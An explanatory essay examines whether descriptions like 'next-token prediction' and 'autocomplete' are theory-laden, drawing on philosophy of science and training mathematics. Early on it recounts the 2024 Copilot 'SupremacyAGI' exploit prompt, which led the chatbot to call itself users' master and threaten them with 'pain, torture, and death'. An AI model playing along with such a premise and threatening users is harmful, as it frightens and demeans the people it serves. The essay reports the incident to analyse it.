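# Are "next-token prediction", "autocomplete" and "role-play" neutral descriptions of language models?

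## What does it mean to call a description of a language model theory-laden?

Philosophers of science call a description theory-laden when its meaning or correct use depends on assumptions that someone could dispute. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text a small piece at a time, working out each piece from the text before it. People tend to describe them in the words they use for one another, saying that a model believed, wanted or lied about something. Many researchers object that this assumes the program has a mind before anyone has shown that it has one. They say instead that the model is "just predicting the next token", that it is "autocomplete", or that it is "only role-playing". Hardly anyone denies that "the model lied" is theory-laden, but people disagree about whether the plainer phrases are too.

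An incident from February 2024 can be described in both ways. A Reddit user asked Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, whether they could still call it Copilot, because they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law that required them to worship it. Both the name and the law were made up. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the prompt went viral, and a typical reply included the sentence "I am your superior and your master." When users pushed back, the replies got worse, and one included a threat of "pain, torture, and death" for disobedience. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched the problem within days.

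One way to report this is that Copilot declared itself the users' master and threatened to kill them. Another is that the prompt contained the premise of a story about a tyrannical machine, and the model continued the story as such stories usually go. Most readers will take the first report as colourful and the second as what really happened. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, observes that journalists, critics and researchers use slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" this way, to declare what the systems "really" are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experimental study of text from language models, answers a similar objection that, since a model only produces plausible continuations, any pattern in its output merely restates a well-known fact. The reply is that a thermostat still responds to temperature in a regular, measurable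 way even if we call it "just" a strip of metal.

In February 2024, users saw words on a screen, not a model continuing a story. To say that the model was continuing a story is to claim that the prompt produced the reply because it resembled text from the model's training. Saying that the model was "just" continuing a story also rules out any further explanation. This may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about the inside of a machine, and a person needs to know something about how the machine works to judge it.

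### How a language model is trained and used

Language models process text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models handle causal structure in text, gives the example of a passage that breaks off after "process of knowledge". The model adds "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding", one token per step. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the tokens it has just added, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A separate rule then picks one. It takes some mathematics to specify in what sense this counts as prediction.

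Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. This produces a base model, which Understanding AI describes as a "supercharged autocomplete". A base model has no consistent way of responding. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because questions in its training text often come in batches. If someone formats the same question as a transcript between a user and an assistant, the base model supplies the assistant's answer.

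Post-training then makes some kinds of output more likely than others. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then had 40 contractors rank different responses, and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to push the model towards the responses they preferred. Lin stresses that this kind of training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than attaching a removable filter to an untouched predictor. "It was trained to predict the next token" is therefore true of every deployed chatbot, but it leaves out part of how each one came to behave as it does.

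A working product also needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the instructions and the conversation so far and passes them to the model. If the output has the form of a command, such as a database query, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Lin points out that this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. So "it predicts the next token" can be true of a single call while "it searched the database, found nothing and tried another query" is true of the model and harness together. A fair amount of argument about what "it" is doing arises because people have not settled whether "it" means the model or the whole system.

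### Where the idea of theory-ladenness comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued that physicists cannot follow the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that experimenters should leave their theories outside the laboratory and record the facts with a free mind. He wrote that "without theory it is impossible to regulate a single instrument" or to interpret a reading. Physicists use a real apparatus of glass and metal, but they always have in mind an abstract one that theory puts in its place, and they reason about the abstract one. Duhem concluded that to state the result of an experiment is in general to perform "an act of faith in a whole group of theories".

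Experiments on language models also rest on theoretical assumptions. A popular test asks a model how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and models have often got it wrong. An experimenter who concludes that the model cannot count assumes that it received the individual letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that it normally does not. The model receives tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure is closer to a limit of perception than to a limit of thought. Everyone can agree that the answer is wrong, but what it is evidence of depends on a theory about the input.

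Half a century after Duhem, the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the point from instruments to eyesight. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler holds that the sun stands still and the earth moves, while Tycho holds that the sun goes round a stationary earth. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east. In one sense they do, because the same light reaches their eyes and their sketches of it would match. But Hanson thinks it too simple to say that they see the same thing and interpret it differently. He argues that theory is part of seeing from the start, rather than an interpretation added to a bare pattern. If both men were shown a certain lead cylinder, Tycho would see a pipe, while Kepler would see a telescope, the instrument Galileo has written to him about.

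Hanson added that the two observers must always see the same thing in some prior sense, or they would have nothing to disagree about. In the Copilot case, they both see the text of the replies.

Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962 and held that what people see depends partly on what their earlier experience has taught them to see. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a blog post that quotes both men, complains that Hanson's wording was vague and remained vague when Kuhn used it. The wording does cover at least two separate things, which matter differently for language models.

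The meaning of a word can include an assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), one investigator thinks of heat as caloric, a substance that an old theory said hot bodies contain, and another thinks of it as the energy of moving particles. Both record a "temperature", but they may not mean the same thing by it. Similarly, "Copilot threatened its users" presupposes an intention if a threat requires an intention to frighten somebody, but not if a threat is any message with a certain content. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that even the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts ChatGPT as a speaker. Technical terms can also carry assumptions. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that even "language model" suggests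 to non-specialists that the system captures meaning, communicative intent or social context.

An assumption can also shape what an observer notices. Kuhn's example is a swinging stone. Galileo, who thought of the swing as part of a circle, would measure the radius, the angle and the time per swing. A follower of Aristotle, who thought of the stone as struggling to fall, would record its weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Kuhn's comparison is a thought experiment, but the history of physics also has real cases. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes that falling drops make, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he turned to photography in 1894, the photographs showed ragged splashes. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some ragged splashes at the time but had dismissed them as accidents.

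Researchers investigating the Copilot replies could differ in the same way. One who thought of the model as continuing a story would vary the story, perhaps by replacing the name SupremacyAGI with a gentle one. Another who thought of it as making threats would test whether the threats continued after a change of subject, or whether a Copilot with access to tools would act on them. Lin's complaint about the autocomplete slogan is partly that it affects what people notice, since those who take next-token prediction as a complete description tend to dismiss what the model can do with its tools.

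Better observation can correct a habit of noticing, as the camera did for Worthington, but more Copilot transcripts won't show whether a threat requires an intention. Someone has to decide what "threat" means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an investigator who sees a patient with a fever and red spots might report red spots, measles symptoms or measles, depending on the rules for using each term. The Copilot incident can also be described in ways that assume more or less. "The screen showed the words 'pain, torture, and death'" assumes very little. "The model produced a threatening message" assumes a standard for what counts as threatening. "The model threatened the user" may assume much more, such as an intention.

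A theory-laden description is not necessarily defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains theory-ladenness with the example of a thermometer. Anyone who uses a reading as evidence of a patient's temperature relies on certain claims about thermometers. If those claims were false, the reading would be useless, even if the person holding the thermometer had never thought about them. The example suggests testing a description by asking what would have to be false for it to fail. Somebody who says "it's just autocomplete" may be making assumptions without noticing. If the assumptions behind a thermometer reading are correct, they seem to do no harm, and without them the reading would be a meaningless number. "Next-token prediction" could likewise be both theory-laden and correct.

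Duhem's own view gives a reason for caution in applying this idea to software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, admirers extended his analysis to history, the interpretation of scripture and theology, which he accepted as legitimate up to a point but declined to do himself. His argument was about sciences that replace direct observation with measurements of quantities that only a mathematical theory defines. Statements about a model's internal workings, or about the probabilities it assigns to tokens, fit that description quite well, but a chat transcript fits it badly because anyone who can read can check what it contains. So the case for theory-ladenness is stronger for "the model was continuing a familiar kind of story" than for a bare quotation from the transcript.

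### Inflationism and deflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues call the two sides inflationism and deflationism. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists deny this. A single correct attribution, of one belief to one model, would be enough to make inflationism true, so an inflationist can agree with deflationists on nearly every particular question. The four philosophers, two of whom work at Google, hold a modest version of inflationism. They would allow talk of knowledge, beliefs and desires under certain conditions, but they urge much more caution about conscious experience.

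They also warn that the two labels are only a rough guide, because most people in the debate argue about one capacity at a time. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that language models do not understand meaning, and Søgaard argued in 2023 that they do. Neither claim settles whether a model can want anything. Cappelen and Dever are unusual in defending the attribution of the full range of cognitive capacities to models, and even they do so without taking a position on consciousness.

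Deflationism is a view about minds, and whether someone holds it need not match whether they describe models in deflationary terms. An engineer who is convinced that models have beliefs can still talk about next-token probabilities while tracking down a bug, and a convinced deflationist can say that the model "thinks" a file is in the wrong folder. Each camp suspects that the other's vocabulary presupposes its conclusion. Freire and colleagues repeat the charge that experts who use intentional language beg the question by implying the understanding or agency in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues bring the same charge against the standard arguments for deflationism, and both charges could be correct.

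### Three claims about deflationary phrases

To say that "autocomplete" is no more neutral than "lied" can mean any of the following:

1. Deflationary phrases are not free of assumptions.
2. The assumptions behind deflationary phrases are as contestable as those behind mentalistic ones, that is, phrases with words such as "believe", "want" or "lie".
3. No description of a model's behaviour is free of assumptions.

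Whether a description rests on assumptions is a separate question from how safe those assumptions are, but the two are easy to confuse. Someone who wants to keep the word "lied" shows that "autocomplete" also rests on assumptions and concludes that the two words are equally justified, even though one set of assumptions may be far safer than the other. Someone who prefers "autocomplete" concludes that it must be a plain statement of fact because it is safer, even though it still rests on assumptions.

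When a doctor reads 38 degrees on a thermometer and then diagnoses measles, both the reading and the diagnosis depend on theory. But the diagnosis is more contestable, because it could be wrong for many reasons, while the theory behind the thermometer has been checked over a very long period of use. "It predicts the next token" and "it lied" might differ in the same way. If so, deflationary phrases would still rest on assumptions, but they would be much safer to use. Duhem and Hanson's general point that observation depends on theory can't settle whether they are safer. That requires examining what each phrase assumes and how well those assumptions have held up in experiments.

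Even if some descriptions are free of assumptions, "autocomplete" could still be loaded with them. A word-for-word record of what appeared on the screen might be one such assumption-free description. A strict reader of Duhem will rightly answer that even this record depends on the software that kept it, but people who disagree about machine minds don't dispute the logs, and both sides can use a description that isn't completely free of assumptions. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested samples of gas by adding nitric oxide over water and noting how far the water level moved. They reported the same levels, but Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things gave off, while Lavoisier came to take it as a measure of oxygen.

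## In what sense does a language model predict the next token?

"It predicts the next token" can be a claim about a language model's output, about what its developers trained it to do, or about how it works inside. The claim about output is true of practically every chatbot in use. The claim about training is true of pretraining but only partly true of later training. The claim about how the model works inside is a hypothesis, and facts about the output format can't confirm it. People who say that a model is "just predicting the next token" often have good evidence about its output and treat it as evidence about how the model works inside.

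### The form of the output

Given some text, a model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a longer passage. This is the chain rule of probability, in which the bar means "given":

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the characters in a story have reached a river and are about to cross. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "old" a probability of 0.1 after "the", and "bridge" a probability of 0.2 after "the old". The probability of "the old bridge" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

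The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who had the probabilities of all complete texts could calculate the next-token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, note that producing a document token by token is therefore statistically equivalent to producing it whole. So we can learn almost nothing about how a system works from the format alone. In principle, next-word probabilities could describe the writing of a novelist who plans every chapter in advance or of someone who picks words at random.

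Writing from left to right makes some texts harder to produce. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone free to write the sentence in any order could pick two primes, multiply them and fill in the long number last. A model that continues the sentence from left to right has to factor the number it is given, which most experts believe takes an impractical amount of computation when the number is large enough. But a person finishing the same sentence would face the same difficulty.

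### Why "predict" fits pretraining

During pretraining, each prediction has a right answer, which is the token that comes next in the training text. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its loss on the token is −log p. Dalvi explains in the blog post *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (2025) that this loss is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls. Pretraining reduces the average of this loss over the training text, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

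If the story continues with "the old bridge", the losses on the three tokens are 0.69, 2.30 and 1.61, using natural logarithms. They add up to 4.61, the loss on the whole phrase (−log 0.01). Lowering the next-token loss therefore means raising the probability of entire documents.

"Predict" is a good word here because we can check a base model's probabilities against the rest of the page, just as we can check a weather forecaster's against the weather. Base models even do well on a standard test of forecasters called calibration, which requires that about 70 per cent of the things a forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the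 model's confidence. In base models that gave short answers, this confidence closely matched how often the answer was right, although nobody had trained the models for it. The researchers argue that pretraining should find easy ways to lower the loss. A model that is 70 per cent confident on questions it gets right only 60 per cent of the time has such a way, because it could move some probability away from its most common answer.

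### Does training on the next token look only one token ahead?

Cao and Vempala's main theorem is evidence that next-token training can produce a system that looks more than one word ahead, although the name suggests otherwise. The theorem concerns a checker that is given the text so far and the next k tokens, and has to decide whether those k tokens came from the training source or from the model. A checker might test for bad grammar, or for a step in an algebraic derivation that doesn't follow. They prove that minimising the next-token loss produces a model whose k-token continuations no checker below a certain size can distinguish from the training source's, except by a small margin, ε.

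The proof shows how any successful checker could be used to improve the model. If a checker can tell the two apart by a margin α, someone could correct the model by multiplying the probability of each continuation that the checker flags by exp(−α) and then rescaling. Cao and Vempala show that this would lower the average next-token loss by at least α²/4k, and that a slightly larger network could implement the correction. So a developer can test for such checkers, without knowing what they are, by training one network and then a slightly larger one. If the larger network's loss is not lower by at least ε²/4k, no checker could have achieved a margin of more than ε against the smaller network. For windows of k = 10 tokens and a margin of ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.00025 per token.

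The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- It covers recurrent neural networks, which carry a running memory from one token to the next. Today's chatbots mostly use a different design, the transformer.
- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which practical training methods do not guarantee.
- The checkers are themselves recurrent networks with limits on their size and running time.
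- The procedure succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9, after trying only two network sizes.

The network's size grows fairly slowly with k and does not depend on the document's length. But the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k, so for long passages the theorem guarantees only that some impractically slow network would suffice.

Real training can also fall well short of the lowest possible loss. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies how transformers learn to tell whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, when the training data contains few long, worked-out solutions. Transformers trained only on next-token prediction needed extreme amounts of data or computation to learn this, while those then trained with reinforcement learning learned it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about models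 that have reached the minimum loss. Together, the results suggest that the next-token objective favours long-range structure, but that a model may still fail to learn it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The first part of post-training usually keeps the next-token loss. Developers train the model on example conversations, so it is still predicting text that somebody has already written. Dalvi notes that the main difference from pretraining is that only the assistant's side normally counts towards the loss.

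In reinforcement learning there is no such text. The model produces an answer, a scoring system gives the whole answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. Dalvi explains the formula for one common version, which combines the reward, the drift penalty and some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. Only the last of these directly trains prediction, although the drift penalty arguably does so indirectly, since it keeps the model close to one that learned by predicting.

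If we leave out the extra pretraining text, the quantity to maximise is

(average reward) − β × (average of log[p(y) / p_ref(y)])

Here y is a complete answer, p is the new model, p_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over answers that the new model produces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible p is

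p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, move the reward inside the logarithm. The quantity to maximise then equals a constant minus β times a measure of the distance between p and the distribution in the formula. That distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

For a prompt with two possible answers, suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The scorer gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and β is 0.25. A's weight is then 0.9 × exp(0/0.25) = 0.9, and B's is 0.1 × exp(1/0.25), or about 5.46. The weights add up to 6.36, so B's probability rises to about 0.86 and A's falls to 0.14. With β at 1, B's probability would rise to only 0.23. As β approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), all the probability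 goes to the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model could already produce. Real training only approximates this optimum, because nobody can list every possible answer.

### What text is the model now predicting?

If people give answer B a tenth of the time, as the reference model predicted, the new model has become much worse at predicting what people write. Its expected loss on their answers rises from 0.33 to 1.78. The developers wanted B, so this isn't a fault in the training.

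Korbak and colleagues offer a way to keep the word "predict", which is to treat the reference model as a prior belief about the text and the reward as evidence. In the example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for A and the reward is evidence of about 55 to 1 for B, so the resulting odds are about 6 to 1 for B, which is the same probability of 0.86. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the formula a similar interpretation, as a generalised form of Bayes' rule. On this view, the model predicts what the reference model would have written, given that the scorer would favour the result.

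The reading is coherent, but there is no body of such text to check the prediction against. The developers also chose how strong the evidence was, by setting β, rather than measuring it. The reward is worth 55 to 1 when β is 0.25 and less than 3 to 1 when β is 1. Neither figure is a mistake about the world, so choosing between them involves little forecasting.

Korbak and colleagues also think that "reinforcement learning" is the wrong name for the process. They point out that without the drift penalty, maximising reward makes a model collapse onto its best-scoring outputs, while methods that match a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that "calling it RL is just a redescription", but admit that their account is preliminary and leaves some experimental regularities unexplained. Still, "updating a prediction" and "maximising a penalised reward"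 are mathematically equivalent descriptions of the optimum.

Experiments confirm that reinforcement learning tends to make models worse at predicting what people write. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base versions of two openly available models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting text from nine collections, which included chats with assistants. They stayed worse even after both kinds of model were trained further on those collections. The RLHF versions were much better at predicting their own output, where their top choice of token had an average probability of nearly 0.9.

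Those models are old by now, but the gap seems to be growing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted nearly 26 million of people's responses in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The differences were small, but in the Qwen family the average gap rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect of post-training depends on what developers train for. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on human responses, predicted people better than it had before the fine-tuning, even on new tasks.

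Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also breaks calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this can happen even while accuracy improves. One reason it gives is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a confident guess never scores lower than abstaining.

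### "It still outputs next-token probabilities"

The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. She contrasted them with a base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which continued a question about the president in 1880 instead of answering it. A commenter replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions.

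Reinforcement learning changes a language model's probabilities, but the model still outputs one for each possible next token. In machine learning, "prediction" is an ordinary word for whatever a model outputs, so engineers who call a chatbot a next-token predictor are using the term correctly. But in that sense, the word implies nothing about what the probabilities are for.

Dalvi compares chatbots with AlphaZero, a chess program that outputs a probability for each possible move and learned by playing games rather than by copying them. A network trained to guess which move a grandmaster made would have the same kind of output. "Predicts" is a natural word for what that network does but an odd one for what AlphaZero does, because AlphaZero isn't guessing anyone else's move. A chatbot after reinforcement learning is somewhere between the two, since it first learned by copying and the drift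 penalty keeps it close to that starting point.

Calling a language model a "next-token predictor" sounds deflationary in large part because people switch between these senses. Chatbots do output next-token probabilities, but that doesn't imply that they are mere imitators. The phrase does suggest imitation when it means "guesses how existing text continues", but that sense describes base models much better than the products people use.

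### Is next-token prediction what the model does, or what shaped it?

Some readers told Piper that post-training merely adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander answered them in his Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), arguing that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

Alexander compares language models with people. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next and adjusting their connections when the prediction is wrong. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding.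 Evolution and sensory prediction both shaped the brain of someone doing a sum, but that person is thinking about carrying the one, not about having children or their next sensation. Alexander thinks the same goes for a model. He cites work at Anthropic on how Claude places line breaks, which involves six-dimensional geometry rather than a table of which token tends to follow which.

The popular form of the argument compares calling a model a next-token predictor to calling a person a survival-and-reproduction machine. He concedes that this is "slightly off", because it pairs next-token prediction with evolution rather than with sensory prediction, its proper counterpart. He uses it anyway because more people already accept the part about evolution.

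Millière and Buckner (2026) make a similar point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* without referring to the brain. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers pretrain them to do so. They argue that anyone who reasons this way ignores the later training for other goals and treats the learning objective as a complete description of the resulting system.

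A commenter at Astral Codex Ten agreed that people and models both predict, but only in "a very limited sense". The commenter added that prediction leaves out why a speaker wants to say something, and that people also generate and evaluate what they say. This seems to be the best objection to comparing models with brains. Predicting that a tiger will pounce is different from pouncing. In a chatbot, however, the software picks the next token using the probabilities the model has just produced, so the prediction leads directly to the act. Predictive coding is a scientific hypothesis about brains, and even if it is correct, the relation between prediction and action may be quite different in people and in models.

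We can also learn more about a model from how it was trained than Alexander's argument suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues used the pretraining loss to predict which models would be calibrated and when, and their experiments matched the prediction. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's objective and training data plausibly limit what it can learn. The fact that a base model was trained to predict the next token explains well why its confidence tends to match its accuracy, but it is poor grounds for concluding that no model can reason.

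If the training objective doesn't show what is inside a model, it doesn't show that there is anything impressive inside either. Alexander writes that the inside "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". He may be right, but the distinction between levels doesn't support that guess, and only experiments on the models themselves can test it. Another reader in the thread drew a more careful conclusion, that models might never be intelligent or conscious, but that whether they are next-token predictors has no bearing on the question.

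### Lin's taxonomy of misconceptions

Lin treats the autocomplete slogan as one of six common misconceptions about language models. For each, he identifies what is true in it and the distinction people lose when they turn that truth into a general account.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or "stochastic parrots" | Developers train base models to predict the next token | Post-training, tools and the rest of the deployed system |
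| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining teaches a probability distribution over continuations | Prompts and sampling settings affect which outputs people see |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store conversations separately |
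| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do have filters outside the model | Post-training changes the model's own weights |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence at a task is different from agency |

The last row covers two opposite errors, taking fluent conversation as proof of beliefs and feelings, and taking next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning. Lin's remedy for the autocomplete slogan is to specify the system a claim is about, including its tools and the rule that picks tokens. He cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The comparison covers a range of models, so the databases may not explain the whole gap, but "it predicts the next token"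 is equally true of GeneGPT and the models that scored near zero.

Lin still grants that, "at the mechanistic level", current models are next-token predictors trained by minimising cross-entropy. This concedes too much, because next-token probabilities are a model's output and minimising cross-entropy is part of its training, and neither describes the steps by which the model computes that output. The description "it outputs a probability for each possible next token" is true at every stage of training and does not imply that there is some existing text for the model to guess.

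## What does "just" add to "it predicts the next token"?

Someone who says that a language model "just" predicts the next token makes two claims. The first is about the model's output, and it is true. The second is that nothing more is true of the model, or that nothing more is needed to explain its behaviour. Most of the theoretical content is in the second claim, and pointing to the model's output does little to support it. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient "it's just a cold" claims both that the patient has a cold and that they don't have flu or anything else worth worrying about. A cough and a runny nose support the first claim but do little for the second, because flu can cause them too.

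People who say that a model "just" predicts tokens mean to deny that it does certain other things, usually including thinking, understanding and wanting. If they meant that nothing else is true of the model, they would be wrong about every model, because a chatbot that predicts tokens also multiplies numbers, translates French and uses electricity. They often don't say which things they are denying, so two people can agree that a model just predicts tokens while ruling out quite different things.

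Some writers do say what "just" excludes. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2025, in a passage quoted by The Argument, that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) denies that a model has any communicative intent, or any opinion, attitude or belief about Mao, because "it just models a distribution of token sequences". The paper's evidence is that trivial changes of wording, which a person would tolerate, can change a model's answers. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what models lack, but it comes from observing how they respond to wording, not from the fact that they output token probabilities, since a system that does so could be sensitive to such changes or indifferent to them.

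The blog post *Against LLM reductionism* grants that "just" phrases contain some truth but objects that they "smuggle in corollaries", for instance that models only memorise and can't cope with unfamiliar data. Cybernetic Forests' sceptical essay *What Machines Don't Know* concedes that "next-token predictors" is an oversimplification and suggests "incredibly complicated next-token predictors" instead. That phrase avoids implying that the machinery is simple, but it leaves open whether the complications include anything worth calling a belief.

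### Justaism

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this habit the religion of "Justaism". He says its believers call GPT "justa next-token predictor", "justa function approximator", "justa gigantic autocomplete" or "justa stochastic parrot", and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa science-fiction fantasy".

Aaronson was working part-time for OpenAI when he wrote this, and he defends Turing's imitation game in the same talk, so his sympathies are clear. But his complaint doesn't depend on whether GPT thinks. He objects that people constantly confuse the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task or threaten their existence with the philosophical question of whether it will ever "truly think". He points out that someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other. When a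 commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use "Justaist" a little differently, for someone who dismisses the idea that models have cognition by calling them "just" something simple, without specifying or substantiating the capacity they supposedly lack. They exempt critics who document particular failures and those who, like John Searle or Bender and Koller, argue in detail that handling the form of language isn't enough for meaning.

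Hussain and colleagues also discuss people who say "it's just a machine". In its strongest version, this means that cognition is human by definition, so no machine could have it. They accept that the argument is logically valid but consider it too restrictive. Researchers once reserved words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" for people, and later found them useful for describing animals. Because the claim rests on a definition, people can make it without examining a model, and nothing they find inside one could count against it.

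Some opponents of the slogan would reject Aaronson's separation of the two questions. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, write that if models were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat or be blamed for biased output. Aaronson seems to be right about the threat. If a program runs whatever commands a model produces, the model can delete files by predicting one token at a time, whether or not anyone would call this thinking. Blame is harder to settle because it may well depend on what the system is like inside.

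### Four arguments against mental states

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments that start from where a model's behaviour comes from and conclude that the behaviour is no evidence of a mind. Some start from how developers trained the model and others from how it works. Some conclude that mental states are superfluous, meaning that we can explain the behaviour without them. Others conclude that mental states are ruled out, so that they couldn't be the explanation at all. This gives four kinds of argument, each with an example:

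| | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **From training** | A model's reports of conscious experience don't show that it is conscious, because it learned to predict text in which people describe their experiences. | Coherent text doesn't show that a model understands language, because understanding comes from conversing with people and working out what they intend, and models have no such history. |
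| **From mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions don't show that it has beliefs, because successful next-token prediction explains them fully. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game doesn't show that it can feel pain, because only a system with a body can feel pain and matrix multiplication is a disembodied process. |

The arguments in the right-hand column don't need the word "just". Each has two premises, that a mental state requires something and that models lack it, and people can dispute either one. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write. They find this especially plausible for models trained with human feedback, since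 the scoring system estimates what people prefer. On pain, they accept that language models have no bodies but note that cognitive scientists disagree about whether experience requires a body.

They call the prospects for these arguments "bleak". This seems too strong, since a disputed premise can still turn out to be true. But the arguments at least have the right form. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner explain that an argument that commits the redescription fallacy lacks evidence that a next-token predictor is inherently incapable of reasoning, or of whatever else is in dispute. They point out that without such evidence, we could equally argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. A claim about what pain or understanding requires is an attempt to supply the missing premise. The arguments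 in the left-hand column don't include such a claim, so they have to succeed in another way.

### Do the two explanations compete?

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for an argument that mental states are superfluous. The first, Competition, is that anyone who accepts the deflationary explanation has to reject the mentalistic one. The second, Better Explanation, is that the deflationary explanation is better, perhaps because it assumes less. If the explanations don't compete, both can be true. Even if they do, we have no reason to prefer the deflationary one unless it is better.

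In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, she will look in the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there. Suppose a language model is given this story and completes "Sally will look in the" with "basket". One explanation is that it predicted the next token, and another is that it kept track of what Sally believes.

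David Marr's levels of analysis are a standard way to decide whether two such explanations compete. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper on why some words take longer to read than others, summarises the three levels that Marr distinguished in 1982:

- At the computational level, we say which problem a system is solving and for what purpose.
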